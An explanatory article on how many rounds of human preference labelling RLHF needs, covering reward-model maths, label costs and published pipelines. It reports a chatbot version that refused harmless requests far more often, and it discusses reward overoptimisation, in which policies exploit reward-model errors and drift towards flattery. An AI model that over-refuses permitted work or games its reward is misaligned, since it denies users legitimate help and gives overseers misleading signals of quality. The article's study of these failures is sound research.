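# How many rounds of human preference collection fine-tuning needs

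## What is a round of preference collection, and what does it cost?

Preference fine-tuning is one of the last stages in training a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude. By then the model has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing, and it has usually also gone through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers written by people. Neither stage fully teaches the model which of its possible answers people would prefer. So the developer pays people to compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, then adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. This works largely because judging between two answers is much easier than writing a good one. This family of methods is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

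In each round of preference collection, people label answers from a fixed version of the model, and the developer then retrains the model on those labels. The next round uses answers from the new version. With more rounds, the labeled answers stay closer to what the model currently writes, but each round costs money and usually takes weeks, so teams want to run as few as they can without ending up with a worse model.

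### One cycle, step by step

The standard description of the cycle comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues' 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and started from a version of GPT-3 that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning.

First the developer takes a prompt and draws two answers from the current model. In this role the model is called the policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible answer, so two draws usually differ. A rater reads both answers and picks one, which makes one preference label. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by asking raters to rank between four and nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. But those pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model (the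 next step in the cycle) overfitted after a single pass, so a raw count of pairs can overstate how much information a dataset contains.

Labels cover a tiny share of the answers a model could give. The developer therefore trains a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

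Here r_A and r_B are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the probability that the rater prefers A is exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(0.5)), which is about 4.48 / 6.13, or 73%. If the gap between the scores were 2 instead of 1, the probability would be 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual labels as probable as possible. The loss on one label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the 73% example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

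A reward model's predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. A team therefore cannot conclude that the policy has improved by comparing raw scores from the first round's reward model with raw scores from the second's.

The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, each rater would pick the better answer about 84% of the time, and roughly one label in six would be wrong.

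In the last step the policy answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards the answers that score well. The quantity it maximises is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the policy's own answers. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so an answer that became 100 times more likely would lose 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09 points of reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring texts. Without enough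 restraint, the score keeps rising while true quality falls (overoptimisation), because the policy has moved to answers that the labels do not represent (a failure of coverage).

In a new round, the developer restores the match by sampling answers from the retrained policy and having them labelled. These labels count as on-policy data, though practitioners use the term loosely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert counts preference data as on-policy if it comes from the current family of models, even if not from the latest checkpoint. Ouyang and colleagues note that the labelling and optimising steps can be repeated indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies already trained with PPO.

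### The variant without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model. It starts from a known solution. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π_ref the starting policy, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two answers that start out equally likely and have a reward gap of 1. With β at 1, the best policy splits them 73 to 27. With β at 0.1 it prefers the better one by about 22,000 to 1, which gives a feel for how much work the penalty does.

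Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone, with y_w the answer the rater preferred and y_l the other:

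loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The developer can minimise this loss directly on the labelled pairs, much like training a classifier. DPO remains in wide use. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by a method like DPO as typical practice.

The training method affects how much a new round adds. In PPO, the policy generates new answers during training and the reward model scores them, though its scores may be unreliable. Plain DPO trains only on the pairs in the dataset, so a team that runs it once uses answers from the starting model or, if it reuses a public dataset, from another model.

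### Three things that go by the name "iteration"

Papers use "round" for events that differ greatly in cost, and readers can easily mistake "three iterations" for three rounds of human labelling when no human was involved.

The smallest unit of training is the gradient step, a single adjustment of the model's weights. The next unit up is the refresh, in which the current policy generates a new set of answers to train on. InstructGPT's training run used about 256,000 episodes (each one prompt, one answer and one score) in batches of 512, which makes about 500 refreshes. The team split each batch into eight parts and took one step on each, for about 4,000 gradient steps. The reward model stayed fixed throughout, and raters labelled nothing during the run.

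A round of human labels is the largest and by far the slowest kind of data refresh. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to learn from preferences. Offline learning uses a fixed dataset. Purely on-policy learning updates the model immediately on each fresh sample. Batched on-policy learning is between the two, since the developer collects a whole dataset from the current policy, trains on it at length, and then collects again. Human labelling in rounds is batched on-policy learning with people as the judges. The experiments in *Direct Nash Optimization* used GPT-4 as the judge, so their iterations are refreshes with machine labels. In the iterative form of DPO in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the labels can come from either humans or an external reward model.

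Some cases are hard to classify. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran eight iterations with human annotators in the loop, but they retrained only a reward model. The answers came from public datasets, so no policy wrote the answers for the next iteration.

### Rounds, labels and two measures of success

The number of rounds, M, is a separate choice from the total number of labels, N. A team that can afford 60,000 labels can buy them all at once, in six rounds of 10,000, or in sixty rounds of 1,000, and the raters' pay is the same in each case. The number of rounds affects which versions of the model produce the answers that raters read. With M = 1, all the answers come from the starting model. Published results often don't separate the effects of M and N, because a second round usually adds more labels as well as answers from a newer version of the model, and either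 could explain an improvement.

Whether a given M is enough also depends on the measure of success. The theory has two, both from the study of bandits, which are problems where a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and sees noisy results.

Cumulative regret is the sum of the losses at every step. For preference data, *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the loss at each step as the quality of the best option minus the average quality of the two options compared. If the best possible answer would rate 9 and a rater compares answers rated 5 and 7, that comparison adds 3, and ten thousand like it add 30,000.

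Final-policy error is the gap in value between the best achievable policy and the one the team has at the end. If the best achievable policy is worth 9, a final model worth 8.5 has an error of 0.5, even if raters read bad answers during collection. Bandit theorists call this gap simple regret.

A labelling team should mostly care about the second. A poor answer takes up a few minutes of a paid rater's time, which the team was paying for anyway, and the comparison may still be informative. But cumulative regret does matter when a company collects labels from live users, as OpenAI does when ChatGPT shows someone two answers and asks which is better, because bad answers then reach customers.

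The two measures can pull against each other. A theorem in *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that the tighter the guarantee on cumulative regret, the larger the smallest simple regret a learner can promise. The reason is fairly intuitive: keeping cumulative regret low means rarely trying options that look inferior, and then the learner has little evidence that they really are inferior. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) states the bound as

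simple regret ≥ exp(−C × cumulative regret)

for some positive constant C. If cumulative regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials n, which is what good bandit algorithms achieve, the right-hand side shrinks like a power of 1/n. Simply trying every option equally often makes simple regret vanish exponentially fast, which is much better once n is large. Work on preference learning carries the same warning: *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the quality of the output policy as a separate target, because low cumulative regret guarantees nothing about the last policy. A theorem that a few batches suffice for low cumulative regret therefore does not, on its own, tell a labelling team that a few rounds will do.

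### The price of a label

Estimates for one human comparison run from ten cents to more than ten dollars. Lambert puts the price as of 2026 at around $1 or higher, sometimes above $10 per prompt. Banerjee and colleagues use $1.30 to $1.55, which covers only labour. They calculated this from a project published in 2022, dividing the $60,000 or more it paid crowdworkers by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Liu and colleagues report $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Their annotators could use search engines and AI assistants, and some of the paper's authors took part without pay, so an outside buyer should probably not expect that price.

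Much of the spread comes from differences in reading time. Liu and colleagues' annotators took ten seconds to five minutes per pair. The raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), who read long answers to deliberately difficult prompts, took 419 seconds just to choose between two answers. At $15 an hour, that is $1.75 per comparison before any vendor margin. Having the raters also mark the passages they liked and disliked added only 9% to the time, probably because they had already spent most of it reading carefully.

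A machine label costs about a cent. Banerjee and colleagues compared human and machine labels at matched budgets on three models of seven to eight billion parameters, and human labels never did better. Human labels pulled ahead on general helpfulness only with $13,000 of human data against at most $1,000 of synthetic data, and then for only two of the three models. On summarisation they never caught up. An AI judge scored the comparisons, which might favour models trained on another AI's preferences. The researchers checked the judge against two human annotators and found similar agreement, but on only 50 comparisons per task. According to Lambert, the leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so there is still a market for it.

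### What a round costs beyond its labels

Retraining a small model is cheap. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on hardware that rented for $1.75 an hour. At the paper's estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per label, 10,000 human labels would cost $5,000 to $10,000. The experiment used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so its training cost is at the low end. A PPO run on a very large model, which has to sample answers throughout training, would cost more.

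After retraining, someone has to check whether the model improved. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters or an AI judge prefer the new model's answer to the old one's. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a true win rate of 52% would be hard to distinguish from 50%, which would mean no change. Comparisons judged by people cost as much as training labels.

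Raters need preparation as well. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants with a test, trained the ones they hired, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. The meaning of a label depends on the instructions. The team asked raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A team may well want to revise its instructions between rounds, once the new model makes new kinds of mistakes, but the two sets of labels will then measure somewhat different things.

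Collecting labels also takes time. Liu and colleagues' team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the whole effort lasted about nine months. At that pace, a round of 10,000 labels takes three to five weeks before retraining starts, and six rounds take at least twenty weeks. A vendor can shorten this if it has more annotators available.

Teams often cannot get preference data at short notice. Lambert describes vendors as short of skilled raters and inclined to serve big or prestigious customers first. Teams have to book work in areas like mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months out, so a team that wants to postpone collection until its next model is ready may be unable to.

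His example of a smaller contract is worth about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a delivery every week. At $1 to $10 a label, that would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 labels. In the first weeks, the buyer and vendor work out what data they want and how to get it, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of these early batches. More data comes later. By week four or five, the team hopes to see the data visibly improving the model, similar to the staged gains Meta described for Llama 2.

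A team needs its training code, evaluations and plan for using the data ready before the first delivery, and a team new to this may not have them. In that case, raters are still comparing answers from a model the team has no confidence in during the final weeks. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model. This is one practitioner's account, and there is little public information to check it against.

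A delivery completes a round only if the team retrains on it and gives the raters the new model. On a weekly schedule, the team has a few days to train, test and deploy that model. If it takes longer, the raters will be labelling a model that is one version out of date. Allowing for calibration, a six-week contract with six weekly deliveries probably has room for three or four useful rounds, and a team without a working pipeline may get only one.

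## How many rounds have published pipelines used?

Some published pipelines collected human preference labels in only one round. Those that kept collecting new labels mostly ran five to fifteen rounds, one to six weeks apart.

The earliest published pipelines came from OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 on human choices among its own answers (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019), and Ouyang and colleagues did much the same with GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues described an assistant that they eventually updated about once a week (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Meta has published the most. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists the size of every batch of labels Meta bought, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the successor.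 *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) follows a chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 generations. The table also includes two recent one-round pipelines, from the *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

| Pipeline | Rounds | Labels | Interval | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues (GPT-2) | 20 reward-model fits in one continuous run; 1 in the offline version | 5,000 to 60,000 | Continuous | Scale AI's workers |
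| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | At least 2 | Rankings on 33,000 prompts | — | About 40 contractors |
| Bai and colleagues (Anthropic's assistant) | About 7 | About 162,000 | Roughly weekly in the last stage | Crowdworkers |
| Touvron and colleagues (Llama 2) | 5 policies, from 14 batches | 1,418,091 | Weekly batches | Vendors' annotators |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 6 | — | — | Human annotators |
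| Nie and colleagues (CharacterFlywheel) | 15 | Not disclosed | 12 to 41 days | Trained annotators, plus signals from users |
| *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* | 1 | None bought | None | Existing public datasets |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 1 | One dataset per model | None | — |

### From continuous collection to batches

Ziegler and colleagues started at the extreme. They bought labels while the policy was training, so raters were nearly always reading answers from a current model and picking the best of four. The team fitted the reward model once before the run and refitted it 19 times during it, at evenly spaced label counts. If the team had N₀ labels at the start and would have N at the end, then by the time a fraction t of training was complete it needed

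N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − t)²)

labels. Halfway through, that comes to three quarters of everything bought after the start. If the raters fell behind, training paused until they caught up.

The offline version of the experiment used only answers from the original model. On two style tasks, such as continuing a story cheerfully, this made no difference. With 5,000 labels on each side, raters split 50 to 50 on cheerfulness and 48 to 52 on vivid description. On summaries, with 60,000 labels on each side, they preferred the continuous version for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, and its results table gives 64%.)

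Those summary results are less reliable than they look, because runs vary a lot and the team could not afford to repeat them with human raters. In the same set of comparisons, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 for only 40% of Reddit posts. That would mean the extra 30,000 labels made the model worse, which is hard to believe. With this much noise, a 64% win is only suggestive.

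Even so, the team thought continuous collection had helped with summaries, but it recommended against doing it again. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training could break the whole run, and by the time Scale AI identified a careless worker, that worker's labels could already be in the reward model. As a compromise, the paper proposes collecting a batch of labels, training the reward model and freezing it, training the policy, then collecting the next batch on the new policy's outputs. The later pipelines with several rounds all work roughly like this.

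InstructGPT made little use of repeated preference collection, but it must have had at least two rounds. A minority of its comparisons came from PPO-trained policies, which could not have been trained without a reward model built from earlier comparisons.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues collected labels in three stages. In the first, raters made 86,000 comparisons of answers from a 52-billion-parameter model before it had any preference training. They chose the more helpful answer in 44,000 comparisons. In the other 42,000, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful answer.

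The second stage added 54,000 comparisons. It used the same underlying model, which now usually generated 16 candidate answers, and the first reward model selected which ones the raters saw. Raters talked to models trained by reinforcement learning only in the third stage, which lasted about five weeks and introduced a new model roughly every week. The table's total of seven rounds counts each weekly update as one round and each earlier stage as one.

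The weekly rounds supplied only 14% of the labels (22,000, or about 4,400 per update). Most of the paper's data came from a model that stayed fixed throughout a long stage, though the paper is often cited as the example of weekly retraining.

The new labels were also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of test comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Bai and colleagues think this is because the later answers were better, and two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

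### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta had the same problem with far more data. Llama 2's raters recorded how much better the chosen answer was on a four-step scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Over 14 weekly batches, the share of near-ties rose steeply and the share of clear wins fell. Touvron and colleagues attributed this to improvements in the model. The raters were also moving to harder prompts, as planned, which may have contributed.

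Near-ties are poor training data. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness reward model agreed with raters 80.7% of the time when the difference between responses was large, but only 54.7% of the time, close to guessing, when it was negligible. The comparisons also got longer, from an average of 547 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. So a label in week 14 took more reading than one in week 1 and was probably less useful for training the reward model.

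Meta collected most of its labels late. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, and weeks 8 to 14 supplied four fifths of the total. The paper attributes the growth to more annotators joining and to their getting faster with practice, so the split is weak guidance for how another team should divide its budget.

Meta trained five successive policies over these 14 batches, about one for every three, so the pipeline had five rounds if a round has to end with a retrained model. Each policy drew on more labels than the last. For the first four versions, the team sampled many answers to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on those. After that it added PPO on top. Judged by Meta's own reward models, Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT at the third version. Reward-model accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended, so some of the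 improvement between versions may have come simply from having more labels.

The third version, trained only on answers sampled from the second, was also worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. From then on the team mixed in the best answers from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem. More rounds give a team more chances to correct mistakes, but each round can also make the model lose skills it had before.

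Meta used six rounds for Llama 3. After each round, it gave annotators several new models, trained on different data or with different methods, and they compared answers from two models at a time. Annotators could also edit the winning answer, which produced a three-way ranking with the edited version on top. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained the reward model, which scored answers, on every preference label collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO.

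### CharacterFlywheel

The most detailed recent account, by Nie and colleagues, covers a product for creating AI characters and chatting with them. They released 15 generations of the model between March 2024 and March 2025, 27 days apart on average. For each generation, they gathered conversations with the current model, asked trained annotators to compare answers, and updated the reward models. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

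The first seven generations came before the public launch. Meta deployed the next eight and tested each for seven days on randomly assigned users. "Breadth" measures how often the average user engaged during the week, and "depth" measures how much users engaged if they engaged at all. The reward-model columns show how often the reward model scored the new generation's answer above the old one's, on prompts from real users and on prompts from internal testers.

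| Generation | Released | Breadth | Depth | Reward model, user prompts | Reward model, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 19 August | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | 11 September | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | 30 September | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | 25 October | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | 25 November | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
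| V13 | 5 January | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | 14 February | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | 25 March | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Seven of the eight deployed models improved engagement breadth, and seven improved engagement depth. V8 was the exception on one measure and V12 on the other, so six models improved both. Only four (V10, V11, V13 and V14) did so by a margin that chance would not easily explain.

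Some of the improvement came from changes other than new labels. V9 was the first version that could generate images on request, and in a separate test that feature raised breadth by 1.7%, which is about all V9 gained. In another test, changing the reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by 1.5%.

V12 is the clearest failure. The reward model scored it highly on user prompts, but it did not do well with users. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model, and they decided that later versions should keep the reward-model win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Their own results fit this rule badly, because V11 and V14 both broke the limit and were two of the best releases. The gap in win rate between the two kinds of prompt looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 percentage points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other deployed version.

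Another setback took longer to undo. V5 refused harmless requests much more often than V4, at 29% against 17% in internal tests. The rate then fell with every generation but did not return to V4's level until V10, more than three months later. The paper describes the process as self-correcting within a few iterations, which is true of some of its metrics but overstates how quickly this one recovered.

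### How quickly the labels went stale

In the same project, Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on all the labels collected up to 23 September 2024, then added batches in October, November and December, retraining each time. Accuracy on the pooled data rose from 65.2% to 74.6% for static chats, where annotators judged a finished conversation, and from 57.3% to 65.0% for interactive chats, where they talked to the model themselves.

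Some of that rise comes from the test's design, because it included three batches that the September model had never trained on. Results for single batches are more informative. On static chats, the September model scored 72.5% on its own latest batch and 57.2% on the batch from 25 days later. Retraining with the October labels raised accuracy on that later batch to 72.1%. On interactive chats, the September model scored 50.3% on the October batch, no better than chance.

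Newer labels improved accuracy on older batches only slightly. Three more rounds of data raised it from 72.5% to 74.2% on September's static chats. Nie and colleagues infer that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences, even though they had kept the annotation guidelines much the same. If other projects behave like this, a team can't make up for a missing later round by buying more labels in the first. But between batches the model changed, the product gained features, and new conversations kept coming in from users. The accuracy figures don't separate the effects of these changes.

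One experiment isolated the effect of prompt freshness. The team trained the same starting model twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from earlier versions. The fresher prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Prompts cost nothing to label, so a team with live users could get some of the benefit of a new round without paying for one.

All of these gains are in engagement, not alignment. The annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and a chatbot can hold someone's attention without being honest or good for them. Nie and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they trained models to predict when users would click the thumbs-up button. They found that the clicks tended to come at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and decided against using those models as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.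 The paper doesn't show whether fifteen rounds would be too many or too few for a team that wants accurate medical answers.

### One round, or no new labels at all

Many teams run preference training once. The team behind BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a small model with very low-precision weights, ran one round of DPO, with two passes over the public datasets UltraFeedback and MagPie. Other models wrote the answers in both datasets, and GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. The team judged by inspection that the training had moved the model towards preferred styles without much damage to its other abilities.

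In October 2026, the Japanese project LLM-jp built and released separate DPO datasets for its 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models. It trained each model on its own dataset after supervised fine-tuning.

These reports show that a single round is enough to produce a usable model. A second might still have helped, but a team working from a public dataset has no raters to judge new answers. An AI judge, like the one Rosset and colleagues used, can rate them instead. As more teams switch to AI judges, the number of rounds they report will become a weaker guide to how many rounds of human labelling are needed.

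### What laboratories leave out

Gaps in the published record make it harder to choose a number of rounds. Nie and colleagues give exact release dates but no label counts, so we don't know how many labels the longest series of rounds in the table used. Touvron and colleagues count every comparison, but their list of batches doesn't show which of the five policies generated the answers in each. The table's newest entry from either OpenAI or Anthropic dates from 2022.

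Rounds often seem to have followed a regular schedule. Meta's preference labels for Llama 2 arrived weekly, as vendors' deliveries often do, and Anthropic updated its models weekly once it could.

Published pipelines show how many rounds teams chose, but very little about how many they needed. Measuring that would require collecting the same number of labels over fewer rounds and comparing the results. Two of these teams did something close to this. Ziegler and colleagues did it with their 60,000 offline labels. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on 44,000 labels from their first stage and another on the same number drawn equally from all three stages, and raters clearly preferred the second. Both experiments compared a single round with several, so they don't show whether six rounds would be better than three. Nobody has rerun Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons with two policy updates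 instead of five.

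## Why does a single round fall short?

In a single round, raters only see answers from the starting model. Training then changes what the model writes, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. It makes more mistakes on the new answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### How the score and the quality come apart

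The reward model's scores are fairly reliable on answers like the labelled ones. But the policy gradually writes more answers of kinds that were rare or missing in the labelled data, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Its errors there go in both directions, but they don't cancel out, because the optimiser reinforces overrated answers and discourages underrated ones. At first the policy mostly makes real improvements. Once it has made the easy ones, further gains in score come mainly from the reward model's errors, and true quality starts to fall.

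*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of overoptimization and gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

Tracking true quality with human raters would have taken a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained much smaller reward models on its labels, optimised against those, and used the gold model to check the results. In one test, they drew many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. Out of 10 answers, the top one was "A sponge", which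 also scored well on the gold model (0.48). Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the small model and −0.34 on the gold one. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which scored slightly higher than the sponge on the gold model. Results for single questions are erratic, and the rise and fall in quality becomes smooth only when averaged over many questions.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed the cause more directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They tracked how often their learned preference model agreed with a gold model on the policy's latest answers, and agreement fell as training went on.

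Collecting more labels in the same round helps but may not be enough. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a single round can miss the best policy even with unlimited labels if the reward model is too simple to match human preferences on every answer. Such a model can fit some answers better only by fitting others worse, and the best fit for the starting policy's answers is generally not the best fit for the answers the policy produces later.

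Overoptimisation has persisted in models newer than those on which researchers first measured it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it is still remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

### Coverage

In a hypothetical example, users ask a medical chatbot questions that leave out something important. The best reply is to ask for the missing information, but the starting model does this only 0.1% of the time. It gives a short answer 90% of the time and a long, padded one the other 9.9%.

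The team buys 1,000 comparisons, so raters read 2,000 answers. About 178 of the comparisons are between a short answer and a padded one, which is plenty for the reward model to learn which kind people prefer. But only about two answers contain a follow-up question, and there is roughly a one in seven chance that none do. The reward model therefore learns almost nothing about answers with follow-up questions, which are the best kind. If it scores them too low, training will make them even rarer.

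Suppose the first round raises the share of follow-up questions to 5%. Another 1,000 comparisons would then include about 100 of them. Getting that many from the starting model would take 50,000 comparisons.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage using the ratio of an answer's probability under a new policy to its probability in the data. The largest such ratio measures how badly the data can under-represent what the new policy writes. If 0.1% of answers in the data ask a follow-up question, the ratio is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000 for a chatbot that always asks one, and 0.05 / 0.001 = 50 for a chatbot that asks one 5% of the time.

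Their main result is that different training methods need different amounts of coverage. DPO needs the coverage ratio to stay bounded for every possible policy, because its loss involves only the labelled answers and does not directly constrain other answers. A method that trains a reward model and controls the KL divergence on fresh samples needs good coverage only of policies near the starting point.

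### What Gao and colleagues' formula predicts

Gao and colleagues found that true quality under reinforcement learning follows a simple curve. Let D be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's quality to zero. After one round, quality is

R(D) = D(α − β ln D)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. (This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty.) Roughly speaking, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors drag it down as the policy moves away. The curve peaks at D\* = exp(α/β − 1), where quality is βD\*.

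If the team divides the same journey into M rounds, each round covers a distance of D/M with a new reward model and contributes

(D/M)(α − β ln(D/M))

Adding up M of these gives

D(α − β ln D + β ln M)

Using multiple rounds gains βD ln M over a single round. The gain arises because the logarithm restarts with each new round, as the policy never gets far from the answers that raters labelled most recently.

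The table shows the predictions for a policy that travels D\*, the best distance for a single round. At that distance, the predicted quality is (1 + ln M) times the single-round peak for any α and β.

| Rounds | Quality, relative to the best single round | Share of the gain from sixteen rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 25% |
| 4 | 2.39 | 50% |
| 8 | 3.08 | 75% |
| 16 | 3.77 | 100% |

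Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount of improvement. The second round therefore adds as much as rounds nine to sixteen combined, and a team that stops at four rounds gets half the improvement over a single round that it would get from sixteen.

These figures keep the total distance fixed, but with more rounds a team could also let the policy travel further. If each round goes to its own peak, M rounds cover a distance of MD\* and are predicted to reach M times the single-round quality, with no diminishing returns.

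That cannot last, because KL divergence is the square of D, so sixteen rounds would multiply it by 256. If one round peaks at a KL divergence of 50, sixteen would reach 12,800. For an answer of 500 tokens, the starting model would then have to give the average token a probability of at most about one in 130 billion. Picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would give each one a probability of one in 50,000. Most measures of quality that people care about also have a ceiling, such as a 100% win rate.

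Even with D fixed, the formula eventually breaks down, because ln M grows without limit. The fitted curve has an infinite slope at the start, so very short rounds look impossibly productive. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and say the result can only hold up to some maximum number of rounds, which they don't know.

They also tried replacing ln D with ln(1 + D), which gives a finite slope but predicted quality substantially less accurately at large distances. It is still useful as a check. With D at 10 in this version, four rounds get 60% of the gain from sixteen, and sixteen get 80% of the gain from infinitely many. The first few rounds still look worthwhile, but the later ones look less valuable than before.

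### Where the assumptions are weak

The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, but the task changes as the model improves. Anthropic's reward model was less accurate on labels from later stages, and Meta's raters recorded more near-ties as Llama 2 got better. Both suggest that later reward models have a harder task, which would make the formula too optimistic. A team that keeps its old labels has more data each round, though, which should help.

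New rounds also leave some errors uncorrected. Gao and colleagues link β mainly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers, which fresh labels can address. They link part of the shortfall in α to ordinary noise, where a reward model mistakes a chance feature for quality, and the ln M term does not correct for this.

Retraining can even make the reward model's errors worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which the policy exploits a blind spot in the reward model, the next reward model is trained on the resulting answers, and the blind spot persists or grows. In the paper's small-scale experiments, this was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true quality. A team with that problem probably needs to improve its reward model before collecting another round of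 preferences.

The second assumption is that distances add, so M steps of D/M total D. This describes a team that continues training from the previous round's policy. But some teams restart from the supervised model each round, as Anthropic did, and then the final round has to cover the whole distance. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found restarting more robust, so the formula doesn't describe what may be the better procedure.

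Labelling teams are most likely to be misled by the assumption that every round gets an equally good reward model. For M rounds, that takes M times as many labels as for one, or at least enough new labels each round to keep quality up. If the team has a fixed budget and trains each reward model only on the latest batch, adding rounds leaves fewer labels for each model and makes it weaker.

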